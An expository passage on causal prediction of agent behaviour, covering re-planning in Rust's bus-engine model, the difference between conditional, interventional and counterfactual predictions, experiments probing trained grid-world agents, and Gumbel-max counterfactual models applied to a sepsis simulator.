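Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, used re-planning to predict how many engines Harold Zurcher would replace at prices he had not faced. Rust had records of the monthly mileage and engine replacements of 104 buses over about ten years. He assumed that Zurcher weighed the cost of a replacement against operating costs that rise with mileage. These include the goodwill lost when a bus breaks down, which does not appear in any accounts, so Rust inferred the operating costs from Zurcher's decisions.

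Rust's estimates were in units of choice noise. For the newer buses, the inferred replacement cost was 11.73 units, and the company's figures put the actual cost at $9,499, so one unit was worth about $810. Converted to dollars, the estimates implied that Zurcher acted as if monthly costs rose by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on the engine.

To trace a demand curve, Rust varied the price in the model and held the inferred operating costs fixed. At each price, Rust solved the planning problem again and calculated how many engines Zurcher would replace per bus per year in the long run. Rust did this for a forward-looking manager, with a monthly discount factor of 0.9999, and for a myopic manager, who considers only the current month.

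Both versions predict the same demand at the actual price of parts, $4,343, because Rust fitted both to the same record. The myopic version predicts more replacements than the forward-looking one at lower prices and fewer at higher prices. A forward-looking manager responds less to a permanent price rise, since putting off a replacement only means paying the higher price later.

The price had hardly changed, so all the observations lay close to the point where the curves cross. Comparing past replacements with past prices therefore could not have produced either curve, and Rust could not check the predicted demand against a real price change.

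Choosing between the curves also required an assumption about how operating costs rise with mileage. If they rise linearly, the forward-looking version fits the records clearly better. *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* (Ferrall, 2023) resolved some discrepancies in the data processing and replicated these tests. But when Rust allowed more flexible cost functions, both versions fitted about equally well. He still preferred the forward-looking version, because the myopic one implied that operating costs rise implausibly fast. Zurcher's own opinion gave this choice some support. When asked which replacement patterns best matched his practice, he chose those in which the monthly chance of replacement levels off at 7 or 8 per cent after 350,000 miles. In the myopic version, it keeps rising to over 20 per cent.

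The assumed distribution of the choice noise also affects the predictions. Christensen and Connault (2019), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, point out that the observer uses it twice, first to infer the objective and again to re-plan. Economists usually choose the Gumbel distribution because it makes the calculation easy, and they often cannot tell from the data whether it is right. Christensen and Connault's method, which applies to models like Rust's, finds the lowest and highest predictions possible when the true distribution lies within a given distance of the assumed one.

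Rust did test one assumption about the noise, that it is independent from month to month. If it is, last month's decision should not help predict this month's once mileage is known. The records were consistent with this for the 1975 buses but not for the newer ones, perhaps because individual buses differed in ways the model left out.

### Changes the agent knows of and changes it has yet to discover

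Re-planning assumes that the agent knows about the intervention. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) calls an intervention pre-policy if agents learn of it before they choose their policies, and post-policy if it happens after they choose and they cannot adapt. To predict a pre-policy intervention's effect, the observer changes the model and then solves it. For a post-policy intervention, the observer solves the original model and then makes the change, so it is correct to assume that the agent keeps its old policy.

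*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a mouse on ice. The mouse can go left or right, but it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese 70 per cent of the time. Suppose someone changes the odds so that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9. A mouse that knows about the change goes left and still succeeds 70 per cent of the time, but one that doesn't know keeps going right and succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, until it learns from repeated trials.

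Some systems never adapt to an intervention, such as a thermostat that keeps following its rule even if someone rewires the heater to cool the room. Kenton and colleagues note that most programs trained by reinforcement learning are similar, because their policies stop changing when training ends. Re-planning can predict what such a program would do after retraining in the changed environment, but until then the old policy better predicts its behavior.

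An agent's expectations about timing matter as well. The bus manager's response to a fee of 4 depends on when the manager expects it to start and end:

| Fee | What the manager expects | Chance of replacing a worn engine this month |
|---|---|---|
| Starts next month, unannounced | No fee | 0.88 |
| Starts next month, announced | A permanent fee from next month | 0.97 |
| Already in force | A permanent fee | 0.34 |
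| Already in force | A fee for this month only | 0.12 |

An announcement can thus change behaviour before the intervention happens, in the direction opposite to the intervention's own effect. The last two rows show the same effect as Lucas's tax credit, because a fee that will soon end gives the manager more reason to wait.

Lucas concluded that observers can predict how people will respond to a government measure only if both share a view of how it works. Governments that want to forecast the response of the public, he wrote, "must take the latter into their confidence." If a government changes its conduct without explanation, people find out gradually and may at first mistake the change for random variation. An observer would then need a model of how people learn to predict their response.

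When several agents interact, the effect of an intervention also depends on which of them know about it. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* uses an example in which a worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and a firm can see only whether the worker has a degree. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and a degree subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if the worker is lazy. If somebody forces the worker to take a degree without the firm's knowledge, the firm keeps its old hiring rule. The worker's expected payoff is then 3.5 if the firm hires graduates and −1.5 if it rejects them. If officials instead assign degrees by a fair coin flip and tell the firm, a degree no longer indicates anything about the worker. The firm's best response is then to hire everyone, which gives the worker an expected payoff of 4.25.

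Mishra and colleagues extend this to cases where each agent knows about some interventions but not others. Economists face similar problems when they study competing firms, because each firm's best plan depends on what its rivals do. Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021) explain in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* that models of this competition usually have several equilibria, meaning sets of plans in which each firm's plan is a best response to the others. Re-planning may then give several predictions for the same intervention.

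### A blocked route

Uncertainty about the objective carries over into the prediction. For example, an agent can go to goal G, which is two steps away and gives a reward of 10, or to goal H, which is one step away and gives an unknown reward h. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, G is worth 10 × 0.9² = 8.1 and H is worth 0.9h. The observer initially treats every h between 0 and 10 as equally likely, then sees the agent go to G. If the agent plans exactly, this rules out values of h above 9 and leaves the rest equally likely.

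A block then puts G five steps away, which lowers its value to 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.90. An agent that knows about the block will switch to H if 0.9h is more than 5.90, which means h must be above 6.56. The values between 6.56 and 9 make up 27 per cent of the remaining range, so the predicted chance of switching is 27 per cent.

Copying the old policy would give a chance of zero, and so would re-planning with the average value of h, which is 4.5. Ramachandran and Amir's result supports planning with the average reward when the goal is to choose actions that lose little value. To predict what the agent will do, the observer should instead re-plan for each possible objective and weight each prediction by that objective's probability.

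The chance of switching depends heavily on the discount factor. It is 49 per cent with a factor of 0.8 but only 3 per cent with 0.99, because the detour barely reduces a patient agent's discounted reward.

Choice noise changes the effect of the block more than it changes the prediction of what the agent will do after it. If the agent chooses between the two routes with a Boltzmann policy at β = 1, the predicted chance that it goes to H after the block is still about 27 per cent. But this agent has about a 9 per cent chance of going to H on its next trip even without a block. The block therefore raises the chance by 18 percentage points, compared with 27 for the exact planner.

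If the agent doesn't know about the block, it first steps towards G. What it does next depends on where it finds the block. If it has to turn back after one step, both goals are one step further away than they were from the start, so the chance that it ends up at H is still 27 per cent. But if the detour begins where the agent is standing, G is four steps away and H is two. The agent then turns back only if h is above 8.1, which has a probability of 10 per cent.

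### Does the objective stay fixed?

These predictions all assume that the intervention leaves the agent's objective unchanged, except for any payoffs the intervention deliberately alters. Hao and colleagues build this assumption into their definition of the problem. An observer with records from two settings can test the assumption by fitting one objective to both records, then a separate objective to each. If the separate objectives fit better by more than chance would explain, the observer should reject the assumption. The test must allow for different amounts of noise in the two settings.

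Rust ran a test of this kind across groups of buses and rejected the hypothesis that they shared the same costs. New engines cost about 25 per cent more for the 1979 buses than for the 1975 buses, yet Zurcher replaced the 1979 buses' engines about 57,600 miles earlier on average. An observer who kept the operating costs inferred from the 1975 buses and raised only the engine price would have predicted later replacements. Rust explains the earlier replacements by suggesting that Zurcher expected operating costs to rise more than twice as fast on the newer buses.

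Zurcher may have had the same aims for the newer buses. The inferred reward function combined his aims with facts about the engines, and those facts changed. An observer with separate data on maintenance costs and breakdowns could have updated the facts without changing the aims.

A similar problem arises when the observer mistakes a means for an end. Suppose a walker always heads for a station, and the observer infers a reward for being there. If the railway cancels all the trains, the model still predicts that the walker will go to the station, because the inferred reward doesn't depend on the trains. In the example of the blocked route, a flood that blocks the road to G might also close the shop that made G worth visiting.

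Some interventions change the agent's objective. A fee might convince the bus manager that the company disapproves of replacements, which would discourage them more than the amount of the fee alone. Developers who retrain a program for a new environment may also change its reward. The observer then has to model the new objective as part of the intervention.

A prediction can fail even if the objective has not changed. Suppose the company introduces a permanent fee of 4, and the manager replaces worn engines 12 per cent of the time instead of the predicted 34 per cent. The manager may have come to dislike replacements. But a manager with the original objective would behave exactly the same way if they heard a false rumour every month that the fee was about to end.

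## How do conditional, interventional and counterfactual predictions differ?

The predictions about fees and blocked routes were interventional. The same model of an agent can also give conditional predictions, which assume that nobody interferes, and counterfactual predictions, which are about a past occasion. Bareinboim and colleagues associate conditional questions with seeing, interventional ones with doing and counterfactual ones with imagining. Questions of different kinds can have very different answers even when they are worded similarly.

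### Red and green pills

The following example is adapted from *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020). A room contains a red pill and a green pill. It has a left gate and a right gate, only one of which is open at a time. Half the agents that visit love red pills and half love green ones. Red-lovers find the left gate open with probability 0.8 and green-lovers with probability 0.2, perhaps because they come at different times of day. Whichever gate is open, an agent takes its favourite pill with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the other by mistake. The observer knows these probabilities and sees which gate is open and which pill the agent takes, but not which colour the agent loves.

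In the notation of structural causal models, the objective R influences both the state S (the open gate) and the action A (the pill). The choice noise N determines whether the agent slips. The gate does not affect which pill the agent takes.

Suppose first that an agent finds the left gate open, and nobody has interfered. The open gate is a sign that the agent loves red, and raises the probability of that objective from 0.5 to 0.8. The conditional prediction is therefore:

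P(A = red | S = left) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Now suppose that somebody opens the left gate without regard to who is coming. The gate is no longer a sign of anything, so both objectives keep their probability of 0.5. The interventional prediction is:

P(A = red | do(S = left)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.50

Both predictions average the same choice probabilities, P(A | S, R), over the possible objectives. The conditional prediction weights each objective by P(R | S), its probability given the gate, and the interventional prediction weights it by P(R), its probability in the whole population. An observer who confused the two would expect more agents to take red if somebody kept the left gate open all day, even though the gate doesn't affect what agents choose. The two predictions agree once the observer knows the objective, because a red-lover takes red with probability 0.9 in either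 case.

The same confusion can arise in any MDP, because an agent's earlier actions help determine its current state. Someone who walked to the station probably wanted to go there, but someone whom a taxi driver dropped there by mistake may have wanted to go anywhere.

The counterfactual question concerns one past visit. An agent found the right gate open and took the red pill. Would it have taken the red pill if the left gate had been open instead? The probability that it would have is written P(A_left = red | S = right, A = red), where A_left is the pill the agent would have taken on that same visit with the left gate open. The observed gate (right) contradicts the supposed gate (left), so no single run of the process can contain both.

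### Abduction, action and prediction

Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question has three steps, known as abduction, action and prediction. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, trace it to work that Alexander Balke and Pearl published in 1994. For the agent that took red at the right gate, the steps are as follows:

1. Abduction: update the unobserved factors on what the observer saw. Either the agent loves red and did not slip, which has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09, or it loves green and slipped, which has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.692 and 0.308.
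2. Action: replace the equation for the gate with "left" and leave the other equations alone.
3. Prediction: run the changed model with the updated factors. A red-lover that does not slip takes red, and so does a green-lover that slips, so the agent would certainly have taken the red pill.

The answer of 1 assumes that whether the agent slips is the same as in the actual visit. If the observer keeps only what they learned about the objective from the actual visit and redraws the choice noise, the probability of red is 0.692 × 0.9 + 0.308 × 0.1 = 0.654.

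That is also the forecast for the agent's next visit if somebody sets the gate to left. The observer still assigns probability 0.692 to the agent loving red, and the agent has a new chance to slip. So a strict counterfactual differs from a forecast for the same agent only in holding the noise fixed.

If nobody sets the gate on the next visit and the agent happens to find the left one open, the gate is further evidence about the objective. The three predictions for this agent are:

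| Occasion | Probability that the agent loves red | Choice noise | Chance of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next visit, the agent finds the left gate open | 0.90 | New | 0.82 |
| Next visit, somebody sets the gate to left | 0.692 | New | 0.654 |
| The same visit, had the left gate been open | 0.692 | Carried over | 1 |

### Which noise carries over?

Whether to carry the slip over to the counterfactual depends on what caused it. If the agent misread the labels because it had forgotten its glasses, it would have misread them at either gate. If it slipped because somebody jostled it just inside the right gate, it would probably not have slipped at the left one.

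Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, points out that when a cause and an outcome have two values each, the outcome can respond to the cause in only four ways. On a given visit, an agent would take red at either gate, green at either gate, red only at the left gate, or red only at the right gate. A model of choice noise assigns a probability to each response. Here are three models for red-lovers. The models for green-lovers are the same with the colours exchanged.

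| Response on a given visit | Same slip at both gates | Separate slips | Never a slip at both gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red at either gate | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Red only at the left gate | 0 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Red only at the right gate | 0 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Green at either gate | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Counterfactual prediction for any agent seen taking red at the right gate | 1 | 0.654 | 0.615 |

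In every column, a red-lover takes red with probability 0.9 at each gate. The three models therefore make the same conditional and interventional predictions, and no record of gates and pills could be used to distinguish them. The values 1 and 0.615 are the highest and lowest possible for any model with these choice probabilities.

Being able to replay a program's random numbers may not be enough to determine the counterfactual prediction. Suppose a program draws a number between 0 and 1, and takes the first pill on its list if the number is below that pill's probability. If the list always starts with red, replaying the same number at the other gate gives the same pill, so the counterfactual prediction is 1. If the list starts with red at the right gate and green at the left, the prediction is 0.615. The order of the list doesn't affect the program's policy, and a programmer might never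 think about it.

When an intervention changes the value of an action, the choice noise also affects how often the intervention would have changed a decision. For the bus manager with β = 1, replacing a worn engine is worth 8 and keeping it is worth 6. In March the manager kept a worn engine. Would a discount worth 2, for that month only, have led to a replacement? The discount raises the value of replacing to 10, so if the noise is redrawn, the probability of a replacement is 0.98.

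In the economists' account of noise, the manager had a private reason for keeping the engine in March and would still have had it if the discount had been offered. That reason must have been worth more than 2, and the manager would have kept the engine despite the discount only if it was worth more than 4. With Gumbel shocks, the reason is worth more than 4 in 15 per cent of the months in which a manager keeps a worn engine, so the probability that the discount would have changed the decision is 0.85. Kang proved that the two accounts of noise predict identical behaviour, so nobody could tell from a maintenance log which answer is right.

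The range can be much wider for outcomes with more than two possible values. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, describes an imaginary drug trial in which average health is 7.8 at a dose of 4 and 9.7 at a dose of 6, with a standard deviation of 1 at every dose. Alice received a dose of 4 and scored 5. At a dose of 6, she would have scored 6.9 if patients keep their rank when the dose changes, or 12.6 if the ranks reverse. Both assumptions fit the trial perfectly. De Lara concludes that an analyst must choose such an assumption and should state it separately from what the data support.

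### Experiments on trained agents

Déletang and colleagues used all three kinds of prediction to study programs that were trained by reinforcement learning and moved around small grid worlds. The researchers treated the programs as black boxes whose training they did not know. They estimated the probabilities for each causal model from simulated runs, typically 1,000.

In the grass-sand maze, an agent walks up a corridor and turns left or right to collect a pill. One type of floor always goes with a pill on the left and the other with a pill on the right. The researchers had trained agent A only in mazes of this kind, and agent B in mazes with every combination of floor and pill. They then moved the pill at random, without changing the floor, and in a separate test changed the floor at random. These were the results:

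| Prediction | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Turns left, given that the pill is on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Turns left when somebody puts the pill on the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Turns right when somebody puts the pill on the right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Turns left when somebody lays the floor that went with left | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| Turns right when somebody lays the floor that went with right | 0.987 | 0.497 |

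Agent A was following the floor, so it had about an even chance of success when the pill was moved. In undisturbed mazes, however, both agents appeared to want the pill. An observer who inferred an objective from those runs alone could have attributed the same desire to both agents, and would have been badly wrong about what A would do when the pill moved.

The researchers used another maze to test whether agents remembered a cue at the start of a wide corridor that showed which way to turn at the end. Two agents, one with internal memory and one without, each turned the right way at least 97 per cent of the time. The researchers then pushed each agent to the opposite wall partway along the corridor. The agent with memory still turned correctly with probability 0.996. The agent without memory had been keeping track of the cue by walking along one wall, and after a push it turned correctly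 with probability 0.107 for one cue and 0.004 for the other.

In a third test, the researchers moved a reward around a square room. An agent that had trained only with rewards in the south of the room collected 99 per cent of those placed there, but 71 per cent in the west, 51 per cent in the east and 23 per cent in the north. The success rates alone do not show whether the agent wanted the reward everywhere but lacked the skill to reach it, or had learned only to go south.

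Déletang and colleagues used the gated room to test a counterfactual. They trained one agent to collect red pills and another to collect green ones, and used both to estimate how often each type takes each colour. They then considered an unknown agent, equally likely to be of either type, that took a red pill with one gate open. The open gate was chosen at random, so it gave no evidence about the agent's type. Taking the red pill raised the probability that the agent was the red-collecting type to 0.996, and the probability that it would have taken red with the other gate open was 0.992.

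That figure equals 0.996² + 0.004², the result if the agent has a new chance to slip at the other gate, so it is also a forecast for the agent's next visit. The distinction hardly matters here, because these agents took the wrong pill only about once in 250 visits. In the earlier example, where the agent slips once in ten visits, the distinction accounts for the whole gap between 0.654 and 1.

Researchers with a simulator can produce a counterfactual directly. Déletang and colleagues wrote the agent and its environment as fixed functions of a random seed, so they could rewind a run, change one thing and let it continue with the same seed. They point out that this is impossible for an agent acting in the real world, and may be impossible for a proprietary program.

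### Forced actions are not evidence about the objective

An action is evidence about an agent's objective only if the objective influenced the action. Suppose the right gate is open and an attendant hands the agent a red pill. This intervention replaces the agent's own equation for A, so agents that love red and agents that love green end up with the red pill equally often. The probability that the agent loves red therefore stays at 0.2, its value given that the right gate is open. If the agent had chosen the red pill itself, the probability would have risen to 0.692.

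An observer who treats forced actions as choices can badly misjudge an agent's objective. Suppose the company bans engine replacements for a month without warning, and the bus manager keeps a worn engine. The observer is considering two objectives. Under the first, replacement has no hidden cost, and the manager would normally keep a worn engine with probability 0.12. Under the second, replacement has a hidden cost of 4, and the probability is 0.66. If the observer overlooks the ban, that month multiplies the odds of the hidden cost by 5.5, when it should leave them unchanged. The forced month still belongs in the record, because it explains why the engine is worn in the next month, when the manager can choose again.

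The mistake can also hide the effect of an action. In another of Déletang and colleagues' experiments, a reward lay behind a door that was sometimes closed, and an agent needed a key to open it. One agent always fetched the key when the door was closed, and about half the time when it was open. It obtained the reward with probability 0.974 in runs where it took the key and 0.989 in runs where it did not, so the key seemed useless. When the researchers stopped the agent from taking the key, its success rate fell to 0.497. The agent had left the key behind only when the door was open, but the intervention also kept it from taking the key when the door was closed.

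Forcing one agent's action can reveal something about another agent. Déletang and colleagues placed a blue agent and a red agent in a corridor, where both stepped left or right at the same moment. One led, choosing at random, and the other usually copied it. The probability that blue led stayed at 0.5 whatever steps they took, so watching them could not show which was the leader. The researchers then forced red to step left. If blue stepped right, the probability that blue led rose to 0.823, because an imitator would probably have followed red. If blue stepped left, the probability fell to 0.361. Red's step alone gave no evidence about which agent led, because the researchers had chosen it.

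Programs that learn to imitate people can make the opposite error with their own actions. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A program trained on many recordings of the expert correctly predicts that the box the expert opens will contain the prize. If the program has to choose a box without being told where the prize is, it picks one at random. It then treats its own choice like the expert's and becomes certain that the box contains the prize, although the true probability is one half. In symbols, P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ), where θ is the position of the prize and a is the program's choice.

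Over a series of choices, this error can prevent learning. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A program that treats its own pull as if the expert had made it multiplies by 6 the odds that the arm is the best one, relative to any other arm. If the arm then fails to pay out, the program divides those odds by 3, so they still double after each failed pull.

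In two of three runs of 20 pulls, the program settled mainly on a wrong arm. When it treated its pulls as interventions, and so learned only from the payouts, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs. Three runs are too few to estimate how often the error happens, but the arithmetic shows why it happens.

The same problem arises when a language model reads its own output. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is unsure who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In its training data, people who named an author usually knew who it was, so the model may treat its own guess as evidence that Maxwell is the author and repeat the mistake with more confidence.

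Ortega and colleagues propose correcting the error by having an expert show the model, during training, what the expert would have done at each point. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their results can also remove the error, without an expert. They suggest this may be one reason why training language models further on their own output makes them better assistants.

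They also describe a related error, in which a model treats its own action as evidence about who is acting. In one game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners start with a heart. A model trained on these players and told to imitate a winner therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time, although it could win every game by choosing only diamonds. In effect, it chooses its first move as if its later moves would be random, like those of the players it learned from.

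### Can anyone test a counterfactual?

In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (2000), the statistician Philip Dawid argues that causal inference should do without counterfactuals. He objects that nobody can observe them or check the assumptions people make about them, even though the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. The pill example has this problem, because predictions of 0.615, 0.654 and 1 for the same past visit all fit every possible experiment on gates and pills. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that their own counterfactuals can't be verified empirically without a simulator.

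Shpitser and Pearl agree that no experiment can settle some counterfactuals. Nobody can both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated, so no trial can show how many of the treated patients who died would have lived without treatment. But they provide a procedure that uses a diagram of which variables influence which to identify the counterfactuals that experiments can settle.

One of these concerns how many of the agents that found the right gate open, whichever pill they took, would have taken red if the left gate had been open. In the whole population, setting the gate to left leads to red half the time. The half of the agents that find the left gate open anyway take red with probability 0.74, so the other half would have to take red with probability 0.26 if the left gate were open, to give an average of 0.50. This answer requires no assumption about slips and no model of the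 agents' objectives.

An experimenter could also measure the 0.26 directly by waiting until the right gate is about to open and opening the left one instead. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calls a counterfactual distribution realizable if physical operations can produce samples from it. But to answer the question about an agent that has already taken a red pill, the experimenter would need the agent to make the same choice twice, once at each gate.

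Pearl replied to Dawid that a counterfactual is shorthand for an ordinary scientific prediction. Suppose somebody takes an aspirin, the headache goes away, and they ask whether the aspirin was responsible. Pearl interprets this as asking about the next headache, and whether a person who has recovered once after taking aspirin is more likely than average to benefit from it again. Researchers can answer that by following the same people through many headaches, provided the people do not change.

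To run the equivalent test with pills, an experimenter would gather agents that took red at the right gate, set the left gate on their next visit and count how many take red again. A proportion near 0.654 would support the observer's inference about their objectives. A proportion near 1 would suggest that the apparent slips came from a lasting trait, such as colour-blindness, that the model should have included. But if a one-off slip was involved, neither result would show what the agents would have done at the left gate on the first visit. Pearl's reply therefore supports the forecast but doesn't answer Dawid's objection to the strict counterfactual.

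Pearl also argues that when a conclusion has practical consequences, people can test the assumptions behind it by watching what happens. This works better for decisions that somebody will face again than for judgements about the past. For example, a court that decides whether a driver's mistake caused an accident may never learn whether it was right. De Lara notes that formal definitions of harm, credit and fairness to individuals also rely on counterfactuals.

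For choosing what to do next, Dawid's position is stronger. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he distinguishes counterfactuals, which contradict what has already happened, from hypotheticals, which forecast what would happen if somebody acted. He complains that people often call hypotheticals counterfactuals. Economists do this when they call a re-planned demand curve a counterfactual. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), by Dawid and Stephen Senn, rejects a proposal by Pearl and others to use counterfactuals in choosing treatments for individual patients. It calls that approach "dangerously misguided" and defends ordinary statistical decision theory, which compares the expected results of the available treatments. Someone deciding which gate to open for a returning agent needs the 0.654, and would gain nothing from knowing whether the agent's last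 choice was a slip that would have happened at either gate.

The usual assumptions of a structural causal model can make it hard to see how much of an answer comes from the model. Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*, criticise the common assumption that the noise terms of different variables are independent. They argue that it is untestable and lets analysts calculate causal quantities that no randomised experiment on the observed variables could establish.

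*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) offers a compromise. Pearl's method assumes that hidden factors determine how each variable would respond to every possible cause. Beckers shows that these factors need not correspond to anything real, even in a world deterministic at the finest level of detail, because a coarser description can leave out information that no realistic extra variable restores. Beckers argues that if a model contains every real cause of a choice, the result at one gate carries no information about what the result at the other would have been. This corresponds to separate slips and gives a single answer of 0.654. If the supposed gate is the one that was actually open, the answer is still the pill the agent took.

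Beckers' condition is hard to meet for people, because an observer can rarely list all of their private reasons. It is more realistic for computer programs, where Beckers would ignore the random-number generator as an implementation detail. Ignoring it avoids the problem of the program whose answer depended on the order of its list. If the observer suspects that a real cause is missing, such as the mechanic who was on leave in March, the condition fails and the range from 0.615 to 1 better reflects what the observer knows.

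Even with separate slips, the prediction depends on which population the agent came from. Déletang and colleagues stress that an observer can make meaningful counterfactual claims about a particular agent only with prior knowledge of a reference population of similar agents. In the example, half the population loves red, and an agent that took red at the right gate would have taken red at the left one with probability 0.654. The same observation would give 0.86 if nine agents in ten loved red, and 0.26 if one in ten did. The forecast for the agent's next visit changes in the same way. Carrying over the slip gives 1 for all three populations only because that assumption allows no other answer.

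## What would have happened in one particular episode when outcomes are partly random?

Transition noise makes counterfactuals uncertain, as choice noise does. Suppose the bus manager kept a good engine in March and it wore out, as good engines do in half of all months. We can't be sure whether a more durable engine, which wears out in one month in ten, would also have worn out that March.

The probability that a durable engine would have worn out when the ordinary one did depends on why engines wear out. If only the harshest months wear out a durable engine, and those months also wear out an ordinary one, the probability is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. If the two engines wear out for unrelated reasons, it is 0.1. If heat wears out ordinary engines and cold wears out durable ones, it could be 0. In all three cases, ordinary engines wear out half the time and durable ones a tenth of the time, so we could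 not distinguish the cases by testing engines separately.

A counterfactual therefore depends on which next states the same noise would produce for different states and actions. SCMs can differ on this and still share every transition probability, so even complete knowledge of the MDP is not enough to determine the counterfactual.

### Two orderings of the same probabilities

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, illustrate the problem with an action that can lead to four next states:

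| Next state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability under the alternative action | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The agent took the first action and reached state 2. Where would the alternative action have led?

One way to build a structural causal model (SCM) is to lay the probabilities of the next states end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draw a random number U, and pick the state whose interval contains it. If the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, state 2 occupies the interval from 0.25 to 0.5 under the action taken. The agent reached state 2, so U must lie in that interval. Under the alternative action, state 1 has probability zero, state 2 runs from 0 to 0.25, and state 3 runs from 0.25 to 0.5. The agent would therefore certainly have reached state 3.

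If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, U still lies between 0.25 and 0.5, but under the alternative action every value in that range now leads to state 4, so the agent would certainly have reached state 4. The order doesn't affect any transition probability, so we couldn't determine from any data which order is right.

The first answer is also counterintuitive. It implies that the alternative action would have put the agent in state 3 instead of state 2, even though that action leaves the chance of state 2 unchanged and lowers the chance of state 3.

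### Counterfactual stability and the Gumbel-max model

Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition they call counterfactual stability. Let pᵢ be the probability of the observed outcome i, and p′ᵢ its probability after the change. The outcome could have been j instead only if

p′ⱼ / pⱼ > p′ᵢ / pᵢ

For the outcome to switch to j, the change must multiply j's probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. In the example, the ratio is 1 for state 2, 0.83 for state 3 and 2.5 for state 4. The agent might still have reached state 2, or might have reached state 4 instead, but could not have reached state 3.

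When there are only two actions and two outcomes, stability implies an older condition called monotonicity. If a change makes an outcome more likely overall, it never prevents that outcome in an individual case. Monotonicity is enough to fix the answer when there are two outcomes, and for the durable engine it gives 0.2. With more outcomes, stability usually leaves a range of answers. Oberst and Sontag therefore choose a particular SCM that satisfies it, the Gumbel-max model:

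Sₜ₊₁ = the state j with the largest value of log pⱼ + Gⱼ

Here each Gⱼ is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution. The economists' model of choice has the same form, but its draws represent an agent's private reasons. Oberst and Sontag have no comparable explanation of what the draws represent when a patient's blood pressure changes. They use the formula because it satisfies stability and can reproduce any set of transition probabilities.

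An analyst can sample counterfactual outcomes from the model as follows:

1. For each possible next state, draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute G = −log(−log u).
2. Add the log probabilities for the state and action that actually occurred. Discard the draws unless the observed next state has the largest total.
3. Add the surviving draws to the log probabilities for the alternative state or action. The state with the largest total is the counterfactual outcome.
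4. Repeat many times and count the outcomes.

A faster version draws the largest total first and then draws the others from distributions cut off at that value, so it discards no samples. In the four-state example, the Gumbel-max model gives state 2 a probability of 0.77 and state 4 a probability of 0.23.

Oberst and Sontag knew of no other model that satisfied stability and worked for any probabilities, but *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) reports that later researchers found others. Gumbel-max is the only option if the analyst assumes that each outcome has a score plus its own random noise, that the outcome with the highest total occurs, and that the resulting probabilities follow the softmax formula.

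Lorberbom and Maddison (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, propose choosing among models by a numerical criterion instead of intuition. They train a family of models, which includes Gumbel-max, to reduce the variance of estimated treatment effects. The trained models give lower variance than fixed models, even on questions outside the training set. However, lower variance is not evidence that the chosen model describes how the world works.

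### A treatment policy that looked better than the doctors'

Oberst and Sontag tested their method on a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A simulated patient has four vital signs: heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. Doctors can switch three treatments on or off at each step. A patient dies if at least three vital signs are out of range, and goes home once all four are normal and all treatment has stopped. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more.

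The simulated doctors followed the policy that was optimal given full knowledge of the simulator, but took a random alternative action 5 per cent of the time. Oberst and Sontag recorded 1,000 patients for up to 20 steps each, then hid glucose and diabetes from the records. They estimated an MDP from the remaining variables and computed its optimal policy.

Two standard methods for evaluating a policy from old records estimated a higher reward for the new policy than for the doctors', but the new policy did worse when Oberst and Sontag ran it in the simulator. Their counterfactual method overestimated the new policy's average reward just as much. This is because, if the records come from the assumed model, the average counterfactual reward over all episodes equals the model's ordinary forecast for the new policy. The same equality holds for every SCM with the same transition probabilities,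 so choosing a different one could not have corrected the average.

The counterfactuals did make it possible to look at individual patients. For each patient, Oberst and Sontag drew five counterfactual trajectories and compared the most common outcome with the actual one. In 10 per cent of the records, the patient had died but the model predicted that the new policy would probably have saved them.

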